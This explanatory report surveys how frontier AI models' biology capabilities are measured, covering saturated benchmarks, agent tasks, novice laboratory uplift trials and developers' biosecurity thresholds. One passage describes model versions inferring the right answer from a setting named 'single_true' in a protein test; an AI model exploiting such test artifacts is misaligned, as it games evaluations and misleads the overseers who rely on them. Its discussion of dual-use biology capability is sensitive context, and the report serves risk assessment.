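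Saturation makes progress look slower than it is. Suppose all recent models can answer 70 of the 100 questions on a test. Of the other 30, the previous model answered 6 correctly and a new one answers 15. The overall score rises by only about an eighth, from 76% to 85%, but the new model answers two and a half times as many of the questions that still distinguish between models. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, found a similar pattern in real data. Many benchmark tasks were no longer informative, and recent gains were concentrated in difficult tasks that may be relevant to real-world risk.

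The highest achievable score may be well below 100%. OpenAI thinks its TroubleshootingBench may be approaching saturation, though Astra scored only 48.4% on it, or 63.5% after adjustment for refusals. One possible reason is that some answer keys are disputable. Donoughe, in *When AI outgrows our best scientists*, observes that scientists tend to overestimate how much they agree, even on topics that seem uncontroversial. If experts disagree about a fifth of the answers, we shouldn't expect even a perfect model to score 100%.

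Donoughe sees a deeper problem with tests of expert knowledge. Once models surpass the best experts, nobody can write harder questions and be sure of the answers. He suggests asking models to predict the results of original experiments, which can then be used to check the predictions. Developers have begun to do this. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes an OpenAI test in which the model estimates whether unpublished experiments will support particular hypotheses. The test uses only 21 results. If predictions counted simply as right or wrong, one more correct prediction would raise the score by almost five points, so tests like this are still too small to measure how fast models are improving.

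### Tests of agents

SecureBio has also built tests in which an agent has to complete a task rather than answer a question. ABC-Bench consists of three tasks that combine molecular biology with programming. In SecureBio's *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks*, every model outperformed the median human expert on all three. Mueller and Donoughe give the PhD biologists' average score as 24%. Some models scored perfectly on tasks with well-documented methods. They did worse on the third task, which has no published method, and humans came closest to them there.

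The comparison somewhat favors the models because every task required Python code. The biologists had at least two years' coding experience, but they still fell behind the models most consistently on coding. SecureBio also found large differences between individual experts and acknowledges that it is hard to reproduce the motivation of someone with a real goal. In a separate check, a model wrote instructions for a laboratory robot while a human assistant supplied photographs and error messages. All three runs produced the intended DNA, which confirms that the code worked for one benign task in a well-equipped laboratory.

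ABLE tests whether agents can use biological design tools in nine tasks from a dual-use protein-design project. SecureBio has expert baselines for only three of the nine, so the results cannot show that agents beat experts in general. Reviewing 2025 in *SecureBio AI*, Mueller and Donoughe (2026) concluded that agents could use the tools effectively but were inconsistent across a project with many steps. By June 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol had the best results so far on every ABLE task it attempted, but it refused the highest-level planning.

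Refusals are particularly hard to score on these tests. GPT-5.5 sometimes refused a task and then offered an alternative that met many of the original criteria. On several ABLE tasks, its accuracy was higher than the share of runs in which it did not refuse.

A third agent test, ReproBAIT, shows how a mismatch in settings can hide progress. Agents have to rebuild published biological AI tools from the papers that describe them, and their score is the share of the original performance they recover. On the six tasks that SecureBio used to compare the two models, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 69% and Astra's helpful-only version later scored 83%, a gain of 14 points. The gain would appear to be only one point if Astra's score were compared with the 82% that SecureBio reported for Sol in June.

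### Do biology scores follow general capability?

Cai found that trends in other domains seemed to match those in biology, although he made a broad comparison of charts rather than running a statistical test. According to the newsletter *Five Things (June 5, 2026)*, GPT-5.5 scored roughly eight points higher than GPT-5 on Epoch AI's general index. GPT-5 came out in August 2025, about eight months before SecureBio tested GPT-5.5, so scores on the general index rose at about 12 points a year. VCT scores also rose during this period, but the two rates are not directly comparable because index points and VCT percentage points are different units.

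Comparisons between models offer some further support. thezvi's *Claude Opus 5* reports that Claude Opus 5 scored 162.1 and Claude Fable 5 scored 161 on Anthropic's own version of the general index. Opus 5 was also slightly better at virology than Claude Mythos 5, a model closely related to Fable 5. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model matches or exceeds Mythos 5.1 on many evaluations, and that the two differ only modestly on chemistry and biology.

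General capability is a reasonable guide to biological capability over several generations of models, but a poor guide to what a particular new model can do in biology. Irregular, a security company that tested Astra for OpenAI, found that Astra solved 86 of 226 hacking challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Yet the two models scored less than a point apart on the human-pathogen test. Developers can also deliberately weaken the link between general capability and a specific skill, as Anthropic did for hacking when it avoided training Opus 5 on cyber tasks.

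### Points, percentiles and index points

The same results can look like rapid progress or none, depending on the unit. The table below also gives log-odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio of right answers to wrong ones. In the formula behind the BCI, equal gains in capability produce equal gains in log-odds on any one test.

| Change in VCT score | Percentage points | Share of experts beaten | Log-odds |
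|---|---|---|---|
| Average expert to o3 (22.1% to 43.8%) | +21.7 | From about half to 94% | +1.01 |
| o3 to GPT-5.5 (43.8% to 52.0%) | +8.2 | From 94% to 100% | +0.33 |
| GPT-5.5 to GPT-6 Astra (52.0% to 57.8%) | +5.8 | Already at 100% | +0.23 |
| Invented later model (95% to 98%) | +3.0 | Already at 100% | +0.95 |

Expert percentiles make progress look very fast until 2025 and then flat, because the comparison group has only 36 experts. Rising from the 94th to the 100th percentile means overtaking about two more people, and any improvement after that doesn't register. Percentage points are easy to understand, but they make progress near the top of a test look trivial. On the log-odds scale, the hypothetical rise from 95% to 98% is almost as large as the difference between the average expert and o3. This scale would also be misleading if the last few questions had faulty answer keys.

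### Which extrapolations are defensible?

The VCT score rose 14 points from April 2025 to September 2026, or about 9.9 points a year. Extending the score in a straight line gives about 68% in September 2027, and extending the log-odds gives about 67%. A forecast in the high 60s is therefore reasonable if the pace continues, but it is uncertain by at least several points because of refusals and test settings.

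The methods soon diverge, with the straight line reaching 97% by September 2030 and the log-odds line 87%. The data don't show which is right, and the highest achievable score may be lower than either. These figures are therefore not a sound basis for predicting when models will "solve" virology.

Charts of record scores are also biased upward, since a record can never fall. If most new models did worse one year, the line would stay flat, and one lucky result would raise it permanently. Following several tests and comparing successive models under the same conditions is safer. Gains over a few months, such as those between GPT-5.5 and Astra, depend too much on which model versions are compared to support an annual rate.

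Progress on biological design has also been slower than on troubleshooting questions. OpenAI asked models to predict how small changes to a human protein would affect its function. On a scale where 1 is a perfect prediction, Astra scored 0.40 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.30. On a test of predicting which variants of a gene-therapy vector would assemble properly, Astra scored 0.528 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.529.

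## Do better scores translate into success by people?

Unlike a model taking a virology test, a person in a laboratory has to work out what to ask, decide whether to believe the answer and do the work by hand. Researchers have run trials to measure how much models help people who have to do all this. Novices with access to a model have done much better than novices without it at answering questions and at some computer tasks, but in the largest laboratory trial they were no more likely to complete a demanding project.

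### Early trials of written plans

The first trials asked people for plans on paper, which are quick to collect and involve no dangerous materials. In a 2024 study by RAND, 36 people with different levels of expertise formed "red teams", playing the part of attackers. Some planned with the internet and one of two language models, and others with the internet alone. The quality of their plans did not differ significantly, though scores were slightly lower with one model and slightly higher with the other. The participants used public versions of the models, which sometimes refused to help, so the result reflects the models' safeguards as well as their ability.

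OpenAI's 2024 study of GPT-4 was larger, with 50 biologists with PhDs and 50 students, and it used a research version of the model with fewer safeguards. On a ten-point scale, access to GPT-4 raised the average accuracy of the biologists' answers by 0.88 points and the students' by 0.25. Completeness rose by 0.82 and 0.41 points. The gains were not statistically significant, and nobody knows how a point on such a scale relates to the chance that a plan would work.

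In 2025, before releasing Claude Opus 4, Anthropic tested how much the model helped novices plan to acquire a biological weapon. According to Zhang and colleagues, the trial showed notable uplift, which contributed to Anthropic's decision to give the model stricter safeguards. They add that earlier trials of this kind had as few as eight to ten participants. Epoch AI criticised Anthropic for not explaining how it chose the amount of uplift it would treat as too risky. This omission is serious because doubling a plan's score matters a great deal if the better plan would work, but much less if it still contains a fatal mistake. In tests that Anthropic described earlier in 2025, even the best plan had mistakes that would have made it fail.

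Developers have continued to run planning trials on their 2026 models, but a written plan cannot show whether its author could carry it out.

### A pilot study at Los Alamos

In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson and colleagues describe a study at Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government research centre, in which ten employees with no laboratory experience tried to make harmless bacteria produce a precursor of insulin. Five could use the internet, and the other five could also use o1, a 2024 reasoning model from OpenAI. According to Los Alamos, OpenAI supplied the models for the project.

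Three of the five people with the model finished on their first attempt, compared with one of the five without it. After a second attempt, four people with the model and three without it had finished. With so few people, chance alone would produce a first-attempt gap at least this large in the model's favour about 26% of the time, and a final gap at least as large about half the time. Experts also helped anyone who got stuck, so the final totals do not show what either group could have done without the experts.

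The observations were more informative than the totals. In preliminary sessions, volunteers tried a version of ChatGPT that could see and speak, but they found it distracting and went back to text. Its instructions also repeatedly included pressing a red button that the equipment didn't have. Switching to o1 seemed to solve this, though participants complained that its long answers slowed them down.

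Romero-Severson and colleagues concluded that uplift studies should not aim for statistical significance, because people vary too much and samples will usually be too small. They recommended recording in detail where each person succeeds or gets stuck, and choosing a task that almost nobody in the comparison group can complete, which leaves plenty of room for a model to help. But if the model doesn't help much, almost nobody in either group will succeed, and the comparison will depend on a handful of people.

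### The Active Site trial

In Massachusetts in the summer of 2025, the non-profit Active Site ran the largest laboratory trial to date. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial's 153 participants, who had no more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. Most were undergraduates, and half came from biological subjects. An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 of them to use language models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The scientists who assessed the results did not know which group each participant was in.

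Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks (156 hours). Their five tasks represented the kinds of work involved in building a virus from a known genetic sequence: measuring small volumes of liquid, growing human cells, assembling DNA, producing a virus and measuring RNA. The virus was one researchers use because it cannot replicate by itself. Participants received goals but no instructions, and had to pick their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. Those given language models could use any from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, with safety classifiers switched off. Everyone had four hours of training in using language models.

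The team had registered its main outcome in advance, which was completing the three "core" tasks of growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with models managed this, compared with five of the 76 without. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* gives the rates for each task:

| Task | Models and internet | Internet alone |
|---|---|---|
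| Measuring liquids | 82% | 78% |
| Growing cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

None of these differences was statistically significant. The closest to significance was in growing cells, where chance alone would produce a gap this large in the models' favour about 6% of the time. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, that gap was wider, at 79.7% to 62.5%, and significant. But this comparison excludes people who dropped out, and the two groups may have lost different kinds of people. Testing several tasks in more than one way also makes it more likely that at least one result will look significant by chance.

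People with models also tended to get further on tasks they did not finish. Hong and colleagues divided the last four tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of those steps, the completion rate was higher in the group with models. The 21 results are not independent, because anyone who reaches a late step has already passed the earlier ones. Under a statistical model that accounts for this order, the probability that AI access helped people progress was between 81% and 96%, depending on the task.

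### What the result can and cannot exclude

The main comparison depends on the nine people who completed the core tasks. If two more participants with models had completed them, that group's success rate would have been 7.8%, above the internet group's 6.6%. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62. Multiplying that 6.6% by each end of the interval shows that the data are compatible with a true success rate between about 1.6% and 17% for people with models.

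The trial had low statistical power, meaning it could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% with the internet and 40% with models, and a trial of this size would very probably have detected that difference. The actual rates were so low that, by their calculation, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised the success rate from 6.6% to about 12.3%.

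The trial does provide strong evidence against a very large effect. If models had raised the success rate to 40%, about 31 people with models would have completed the core tasks, but only four did. The chatbots of mid-2025 did not turn most novices into competent virologists in eight weeks. This surprised many of the specialists and forecasters whom Parry, Williams and colleagues had asked to predict the result (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*).

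Hong and colleagues analysed the five tasks together, using a Bayesian model. They assumed that the tasks have something in common, so the results of one inform the estimates for the others. The model also allows for differences in participants' skill. It estimates that AI access multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% probability that the true figure is between 0.74 and 2.62. The probability of any improvement is 85.5%. The team chose this analysis after the trial had produced so few successes, so it is better used as a rough guide to the size of the effect than as proof that one exists.

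The analysis that found a 1.42-fold gain on a single task found only a 1.32-fold gain on the three core tasks together, with an interval of 0.69 to 2.35. Multiplying the single-task gain across three tasks would have given 2.9-fold. One likely reason for the difference is that the model group did no better at assembling DNA. Another is that the same people tended to succeed at several tasks, so much of the extra help would have gone to people who still failed at another task.

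The table shows how strong this tendency was. Participants could not try to produce a virus until they had succeeded at growing cells, so anyone who assembled the DNA and produced the virus had completed all three core tasks. In the internet group, 6.6% of participants did both, compared with the roughly 2% expected if success at those two tasks had been unrelated.

In *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard*, Olvera multiplies the odds of success at seven separate steps to argue that an unskilled person would almost never complete them all. This overstates the difficulty if people who succeed at one step are more likely to succeed at others, as they were in the trial. Olvera more convincingly points out that the trial covered only a small part of what making a weapon would require.

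The trial also measured the average effect on a group of mostly young students, whereas the danger may come from a few unusually able people. Five novices completed the core tasks without any AI, which shows that inexperience alone does not stop everyone from doing the individual tasks. It does not show that they could have built a virus on their own, because they worked in a fully equipped laboratory, with the materials supplied and the tasks separated and simplified.

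### Much larger gains on a computer

In the same month, Zhang and colleagues published a study in which models helped novices far more, though all the tasks were in silico. Ten people without scientific backgrounds answered written questions from several biology tests over two months, alternating between having models and only the internet. Another 47 people, who had studied science or engineering and could program, were randomly assigned to one condition and typically completed one longer task. Participants had up to 13 hours for the most demanding problems.

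Access to models raised average accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%, or roughly 3.4-fold. The study's headline figure of 4.16 (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87) is higher because it is a ratio of odds. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices with models scored 27.7% and novices without them 5.1%. The experts averaged about 22%, but they had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, so the comparison may favor any novices who took longer. On one programming task about DNA, people with models scored 78% and people without them 17%.

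The study has weaknesses too. Only ten people answered the written questions, which is a small sample no matter how many questions each person attempted, and all participants knew whether they had access to models. Still, chance is an unlikely explanation for such a large gain across so many different tests.

The one exception was a long virology problem, on which novices scored 58% without models and 53% with them. Both groups had received the key scientific paper for this problem. Zhang and colleagues suggest that models could add much less here because participants only had to read the right source, not find it. The result is uncertain because the models refused some requests and the instructions accidentally left something out. If this explanation is right, much of the uplift on other tasks came from finding and interpreting the literature, which is only a small part of laboratory work.

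The UK's AI Security Institute concluded in December 2025 that major models could reliably write protocols for synthesising viruses and bacteria, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. This is compatible with Active Site's result, since a novice with a sound protocol may still be unable to carry it out.

### Why the studies disagree

In comparable units, the gain was about 3.4-fold on computer tasks and perhaps 1.4-fold on a typical laboratory task. Much of the difference probably arises because mistakes do more damage in the laboratory. A wrong answer on a written test affects only that question, but a wrong choice in the laboratory on Monday can ruin a week's work, and the person may not find out until the end of the week. A novice who follows a model that is right most of the time will therefore score well on the test but may still fail the experiment.

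Overconfidence makes this worse. When participants in the in silico study said they were completely sure of an answer, those with models were right only about 45% of the time, and those without models about 35%. People with models judged their own answers better, but not nearly well enough to plan weeks of laboratory work around them.

More time did not solve the problem either. Active Site's participants had 156 hours, compared with 13 hours for the longest computer task. But cells take days to grow, and the participants were working on several tasks at once, so they could attempt each one only a limited number of times. In the computer tasks, people could revise an answer as often as they liked, and those with models generally improved over time.

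Users' skill at questioning the model mattered in both studies. Zhang and colleagues found that models working alone often did better than novices working with them. On a molecular biology test, the best model scored 49% by itself, while novices with models scored 25%. The novices evidently either didn't get the models' best answers or didn't accept them. Novices who deferred more to the models tended to score higher.

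That lesson does not fully apply to laboratory work. In the Active Site trial, people who used the models more were not significantly more successful at growing cells. Usage ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens (the short pieces of text that models process), and 40% of participants with models never uploaded an image, even though a photograph is often the easiest way to show what has gone wrong. Hong and colleagues note that such difficulties do not arise in biology tests because experts write the questions.

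Trained users might therefore gain more than either study suggests. Chan and colleagues propose that experts could use AI to work in neighbouring fields where they lack specific knowledge. Neither laboratory trial tested this, because both excluded people with substantial experience.

Both groups in the Active Site trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, which fits the idea that some practical skills are easier to learn by watching than by reading. Between the second week and the eighth, participants with models came to think the models were helping them less, while participants without models became more convinced that models would have helped.

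### Bad advice or unskilled hands?

People often take Active Site's result as evidence that a lack of tacit knowledge holds novices back. If so, better models may not make much difference until they can teach physical skills. But if the problem was bad advice from the models, later models could help much more. Joe Torres, one of the trial's senior authors, told Hindustan Times that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong".

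In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans tried to distinguish between the two explanations. With colleagues from SecureBio and RAND, they reviewed the participants' laboratory notebooks and conversations with the models for the DNA task. Participants had to choose the right components and a suitable method before doing any hands-on work. These choices can be made entirely on a computer, so a good model should be able to help.

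The original analysis counted 56 people with models as having chosen the right components. But many of them had requested several components, only some of which were right, and then used the wrong ones. According to the notebooks, only 29 people used both the right components and the right method in their final attempt. Twelve of those 29 succeeded, so the success rate for the hands-on stage was 41%, rather than the 21% that the original count would have given.

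Bad advice was therefore a large part of the problem. If all 60 people who requested materials had made the right choices and 41% of them had then succeeded, about 25 of the 77 people in the model group would have completed the DNA task, twice as many as actually did. This estimate is probably too high, because the people who made the right choices may also have been better at laboratory work. Even among them, 17 of 29 failed, so practical difficulties remained a substantial barrier.

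The reanalysis does not fully explain why the two groups did equally well. The internet group received no advice from models, and 18% of its members still completed the task. The reanalysis does show that the models could have put their users ahead at a stage that needed no manual skill, but did not.

Biologists disagree about how much protection the remaining practical barrier provides. Olvera describes biology as an apprenticeship and reports that students sometimes need more than 50 tries to pipette a liquid properly. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that the simplest routes to misuse need only basic skills, and that inexperience is a poor safeguard. They draw on their team's laboratory experience.

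The trial partly supports each view. About four in five novices eventually measured liquids accurately enough, though so many failed at first that the organisers relaxed the requirement for moving on. More than half of the internet group learned to grow human cells, which the team had expected to be difficult because it requires sterile technique and judging by eye whether cells are healthy. Yet fewer than one in five people in either group could assemble the DNA or produce the virus. Novices learned basic skills without a teacher more easily than sceptics might have expected, but found it much harder to combine them in longer experiments.

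### Trials lag behind the models

Even a perfectly designed trial tests the models that exist when it begins. By the time its results appear, people are using newer ones. Active Site's participants started work on 26 June 2025, and the results came out on 18 February 2026, nearly eight months later:

| Date | Stage of the trial | Models |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Participants begin | OpenAI's o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 are available to them |
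| August 2025 | Participants finish | GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 join the trial in its last weeks |
| February 2026 | Results appear | Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro are already out |
| November 2026 | SecureBio and RAND publish their reanalysis | OpenAI has moved on to GPT-6.2 Astra |

When the results appeared, all three developers had released at least one model newer than those available when the study began. By November 2026, OpenAI had released at least six: GPT-5, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. The other studies had similar delays. The Los Alamos team published its results for o1, a 2024 model, in December 2025. Zhang and colleagues were about halfway through collecting their data when Claude Opus 4 came out in May 2025, and they published nine months later.

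The full delay is even longer if it includes planning. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems and employs one of the Active Site trial's senior authors, reports that the trial took four people more than a year and cost $1.9 million (METR, 2026). That cost falls between METR's estimates for two written tests, $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench. But a laboratory can run an existing written test on a new model almost immediately, whereas a human trial needs new participants and another eight weeks of bench work. METR expects later trials to be faster because researchers now know much more about how to run them.

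Larger samples are also possible, at least outside the laboratory, but dividing them among several subjects can leave each group small. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) compares a pre-release frontier model with internet access. The organisers invited more than 7,000 people and obtained 527 usable teams of non-experts, covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. With four subjects and three experimental groups, each group had about 44 teams per subject, fewer than the 76 or 77 people in each half of the Active Site trial.

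The evidence on how 2026 models would perform in the laboratory is indirect. Rodriguez and colleagues report that newer models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants in 2025 and cope better with badly written questions. They expect future trials to find more uplift. This is reasonable for the DNA task, where wrong advice did so much damage. It is less certain for producing a virus, which only 18% of people with models managed, because the reanalysis does not show how much of that failure better advice would have prevented.

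Developers are also working on the parts of laboratory work that the 2025 models handled badly. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced a test of 100 routine tasks in which agents interpret raw experimental data. Good results would suggest that models could give better help when an experiment fails, though only a trial with people could confirm it.

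Automation could eventually change what a novice has to do. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) discusses a laboratory at Shanghai Jiao Tong University in which agents turn ordinary written requests into molecular biology experiments and operate the equipment themselves. Its users need much less manual skill. But people still built the laboratory, prepared its materials and dealt with some equipment failures, and its published demonstrations involved only DNA and RNA, not living cells. Turner notes that these demonstrations do not show whether a novice could use the laboratory for dangerous work or how much it would help them.

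## How close do developers say their models are to dangerous thresholds?

Nobody has published a laboratory trial of the newest models, so developers use written tests, expert opinion and comparison with older models to decide how much protection a model needs. Since mid-2025, OpenAI and Anthropic have treated their leading models as possibly able to help people with basic training make known biological weapons. Neither company has concluded that a model removes the main barriers to developing new biological weapons, though Anthropic found this harder to judge in 2026 than before.

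### What the thresholds mean

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy are the companies' own rules for handling severe risks. Each contains two capability thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, which OpenAI calls High and Critical and Anthropic calls CB-1 and CB-2:

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Known weapons | **High:** the model could give novices meaningful help in creating known severe threats | **CB-1:** the model could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, to make or obtain weapons with catastrophic potential and deploy them |
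| New weapons | **Critical:** the model could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or could complete the full engineering cycle without human intervention | **CB-2:** a well-resourced team with the model could do work for which it would otherwise have to recruit one of a few world-leading specialists |

High and CB-1 are similar, though CB-1 explicitly includes deploying the weapon. Press reports have sometimes made the lower threshold sound more alarming than it is. Fortune (2025) wrote that OpenAI was concerned about models enabling people with no scientific background to create dangerous agents, but OpenAI's definition of High refers to novices with "basic relevant training".

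Critical and CB-2 differ more. A model that saves an expert six months in designing a new agent, but doesn't help produce or spread it, might reach Critical but would not reach CB-2, which covers the whole project from design through testing to release. A model could also reach Critical through full automation, with no specialist involved. So when OpenAI reports that a model is below Critical and Anthropic reports that one is below CB-2, they are reporting different things.

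Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists an update to CB-2, the company's threshold for novel weapons, among its policy changes. Anthropic may therefore not have held all its 2026 models to the same standard.

### Acting when a threshold cannot be ruled out

Both companies add safeguards when they cannot rule out that a model has reached the lower threshold. This is a much weaker condition than showing that it has.

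Suppose a company sets its threshold at an uplift of 20 percentage points, and a trial measures 12 points with a confidence interval from −2 to 26. The trial does not show that the model crossed the threshold, because the true uplift could easily be 12 points or even zero. But it could also be 25, so the company cannot rule out that the model crossed it and adds the safeguards. If a larger trial narrowed the interval to between 8 and 16 points, the company could reasonably remove them.

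A High rating is therefore a decision about safeguards and does not establish that novices can make weapons with the model. OpenAI acknowledges that wet-lab studies may still change its conclusion about GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic finds it difficult to say with full confidence whether Claude Mythos 5.1 passes CB-1. It applies the CB-1 safeguards partly because Mythos 5.1 is generally more capable than earlier models, which it had "conservatively" treated the same way. By this reasoning, every more capable successor gets the same rating, even if nobody ever showed that the first model met the threshold.

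Readers can easily miss this caution because both companies use firmer language in their summaries than in their detailed biology sections. OpenAI writes in its summary that Astra reaches High, but explains in the detailed section that it is treating Astra as High as a precaution. Anthropic writes in its summary that Mythos 5.1 has CB-1 capabilities, but in the detailed section that the model "may cross" CB-1.

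In cybersecurity, OpenAI distinguished more clearly between being unable to rule out a capability and concluding that a model has it. In August 2026, it announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities. By the time it released Astra on 3 September, it had concluded that the model met the Critical cyber threshold.

### How the ratings have changed

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a set of stricter protections against misuse and theft of the model. This was the first time the company had acted because it could not rule out that a model had crossed a biological threshold, though it had not established that Opus 4 had crossed it.

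On 18 June 2025, OpenAI warned that it expected upcoming models to reach the High level in biology. Its existing models, including o3, were below that level. Under its framework, the company would not release a High model until it was confident that it had sufficiently reduced the risks. An internal Safety Advisory Group would assess the safeguards and advise OpenAI's leaders, and a board committee would oversee the decision. OpenAI had already introduced early versions of the safeguards in several models. It said it did not think it acceptable to "wait and see" whether a biological attack happened first.

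Twenty-nine days later, on 17 July, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and carry out tasks for its user, and treated it as High. In its warning, OpenAI had correctly predicted its own decision, but that decision did not require proof that the model could help a novice.

By 2026, the harder question was whether models were approaching the thresholds for new weapons:

| Date | Model | Developer's judgment on chemical and biological weapons |
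|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | CB-1, below CB-2 |
| June 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 | CB-1, below CB-2, but "a much less clear judgment" |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | CB-1, below CB-2 |
| 1 September 2026 | Claude Mythos 5.1 | CB-1, below CB-2, "with some uncertainty" |
| 3 September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | High, below Critical |
| November 2026 | Claude Mythos 5.2 | Below CB-2 |

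Mythos Preview was the first model Anthropic assessed under a new version of its policy. According to *Section 2*, an outside summary of the model's system card, the new version puts less emphasis on yes-or-no thresholds and more on the overall level of risk. Anthropic ran two biology uplift trials for the model, one on virology protocols and one on catastrophic scenarios.

Anthropic releases its most capable models in two forms. Fable is the public version, and Mythos is the same underlying model with looser safeguards for vetted organisations. In June, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 without safeguards could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but still placed it below CB-2. Both judgments can be true because a model does not cross CB-2, as Anthropic now defines it, if a team using the model must still recruit the specialist it lacks. Such a team would still gain a great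 deal if the model helped it finish a year early, and that may matter just as much to the public as whether the model could replace the specialist.

Anthropic was less concerned about its less capable models. It thought Claude Sonnet 5 would give limited help to people who otherwise couldn't develop such weapons. It gave Opus 5 the same rating as Mythos 5 but narrower safeguards. Opus 5.5, which followed later in September, differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 in chemistry and biology.

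### OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI uses four tests of laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting to judge whether a model might meet its High threshold. It compares the scores with expert performance, usually at the 80th percentile. By its count, Astra passed three of the four tests.

Astra passed one of those three tests, the test of tacit knowledge with a pass mark of 80%, only because OpenAI counted its refusals as correct answers. OpenAI is also considering retiring this test and TroubleshootingBench, another of the three, because models may have saturated them. Without them, Astra would have one pass, on the Virology Capabilities Test, and one fail. These results are reasonable evidence for a precaution, but would be poor evidence that Astra had crossed the threshold.

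For Critical, OpenAI tests whether a model can predict the results of biological experiments, mostly unpublished ones. Such predictions could reduce the trial and error involved in designing something new. The table gives the better of Astra's scores where OpenAI also tested a helpful-only version:

| What the model has to predict | Astra's score | Score that would cause concern |
|---|---|---|
| How well variants of a gene-therapy vector assemble | 0.528 | 0.600 or higher |
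| How small changes affect a human protein | 0.40 | 0.60 or higher |
| How certain viral proteins interact with animal cells | 0.45 | 0.75 or higher |
| How viruses of bacteria evolve (lower scores are better) | 12.58 | 9.40 or lower |

Astra scores below the threshold on all four tests, and by a wide margin on three. It is less certain that the thresholds are in the right place. OpenAI says they were difficult to set for the three newest tests, where it relied on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts. Nobody knows whether a model that scored 0.60 on the human protein test would be much more dangerous than one that scored 0.50.

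The tests also cover only part of the threshold. OpenAI thinks creative ideas are another bottleneck for someone developing a new threat, but none of the four tests measures them directly. They don't measure whether a model could complete the whole engineering cycle by itself, either. OpenAI plans to cover more routes to harm, and regards all its scores as lower bounds on what a model could do with better prompting or more time.

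An older test that OpenAI is retiring shows how such an evaluation can go wrong. The model had to find which of five candidate proteins bound to its target, without being told that only one did. But a setting on the computer had "single_true" in its name, and some intermediate versions of the model inferred from this that only one candidate was right.

SecureBio also tested Astra before release, and OpenAI published a summary of the results. Astra was the first model SecureBio had tested that generated usable protein designs within the limits of the design task. This is progress on the kind of skill the Critical threshold covers, although the proteins were harmless. OpenAI did not think it was enough to change Astra's rating.

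### What decided the judgment on Mythos 5.1

The most detailed public account of a CB-2 decision is Anthropic's for Mythos 5.1. Computer-scored tests alone might have suggested that the model was close to the threshold. In one, Dyno Therapeutics supplied measurements for some RNA sequences, and the model had to predict the values for others and design sequences that would score higher. Dyno had given the same problem to 57 people from the top of the US job market for machine learning in biology. Mythos 5.1 beat at least three-quarters of them on design and 90% on prediction, and one of its eight attempts at prediction beat them all. In a second test, on gene-therapy vectors, it outperformed a specialised protein model used in a simple way, by reasoning alone.

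The model also scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks related to CB-1, above the 0.80 that Anthropic considers notable. It did worse on a test of whether it could design DNA that suppliers' checks would miss, meeting every criterion for only one of ten targets. Anthropic plans to drop that test because it doubts that the scores show whether a design would work.

Anthropic regards these tests as necessary but not sufficient, and it relied on the opinion of people who had worked with the model to decide the matter. Experts in biological and chemical defence used the model to develop catastrophic scenarios, then rated its help from 0 (nothing beyond a simple web search) to 4 (rare insights comparable to those of a world-leading expert). The biologists' median rating was 2, meaning the model saved an expert meaningful time and filled gaps in neighbouring fields. Two of the three chemists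 found it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and the third gave it a 0. Nobody gave it a 4, although the experts considered the scenarios they had developed with it largely feasible.

A separate exercise came closer to testing whether the model can replace a specialist. Frontier Design Group, an outside partner, paired five biologists with people skilled at using language models and gave them 16 hours to plan a defence against an imaginary engineered crop disease. Two of the biologists specialised in plant disease and three were general microbiologists. The specialists' teams scored slightly higher, but the graders could not reliably tell which plans came from specialists, and the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Frontier Design Group concluded that the generalists had largely overcome their lack of expertise, and Anthropic agreed.

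This is the strongest evidence in the card that the model can substitute for expertise, but it is limited. There were only five teams, and the specialists had doctorates in the field but were not necessarily among its world leaders, the people CB-2 concerns. Every team used the model, so the exercise cannot show how much the model contributed to the generalists' success. Seven of the nine participants who gave an opinion thought they could not have completed the task without the model.

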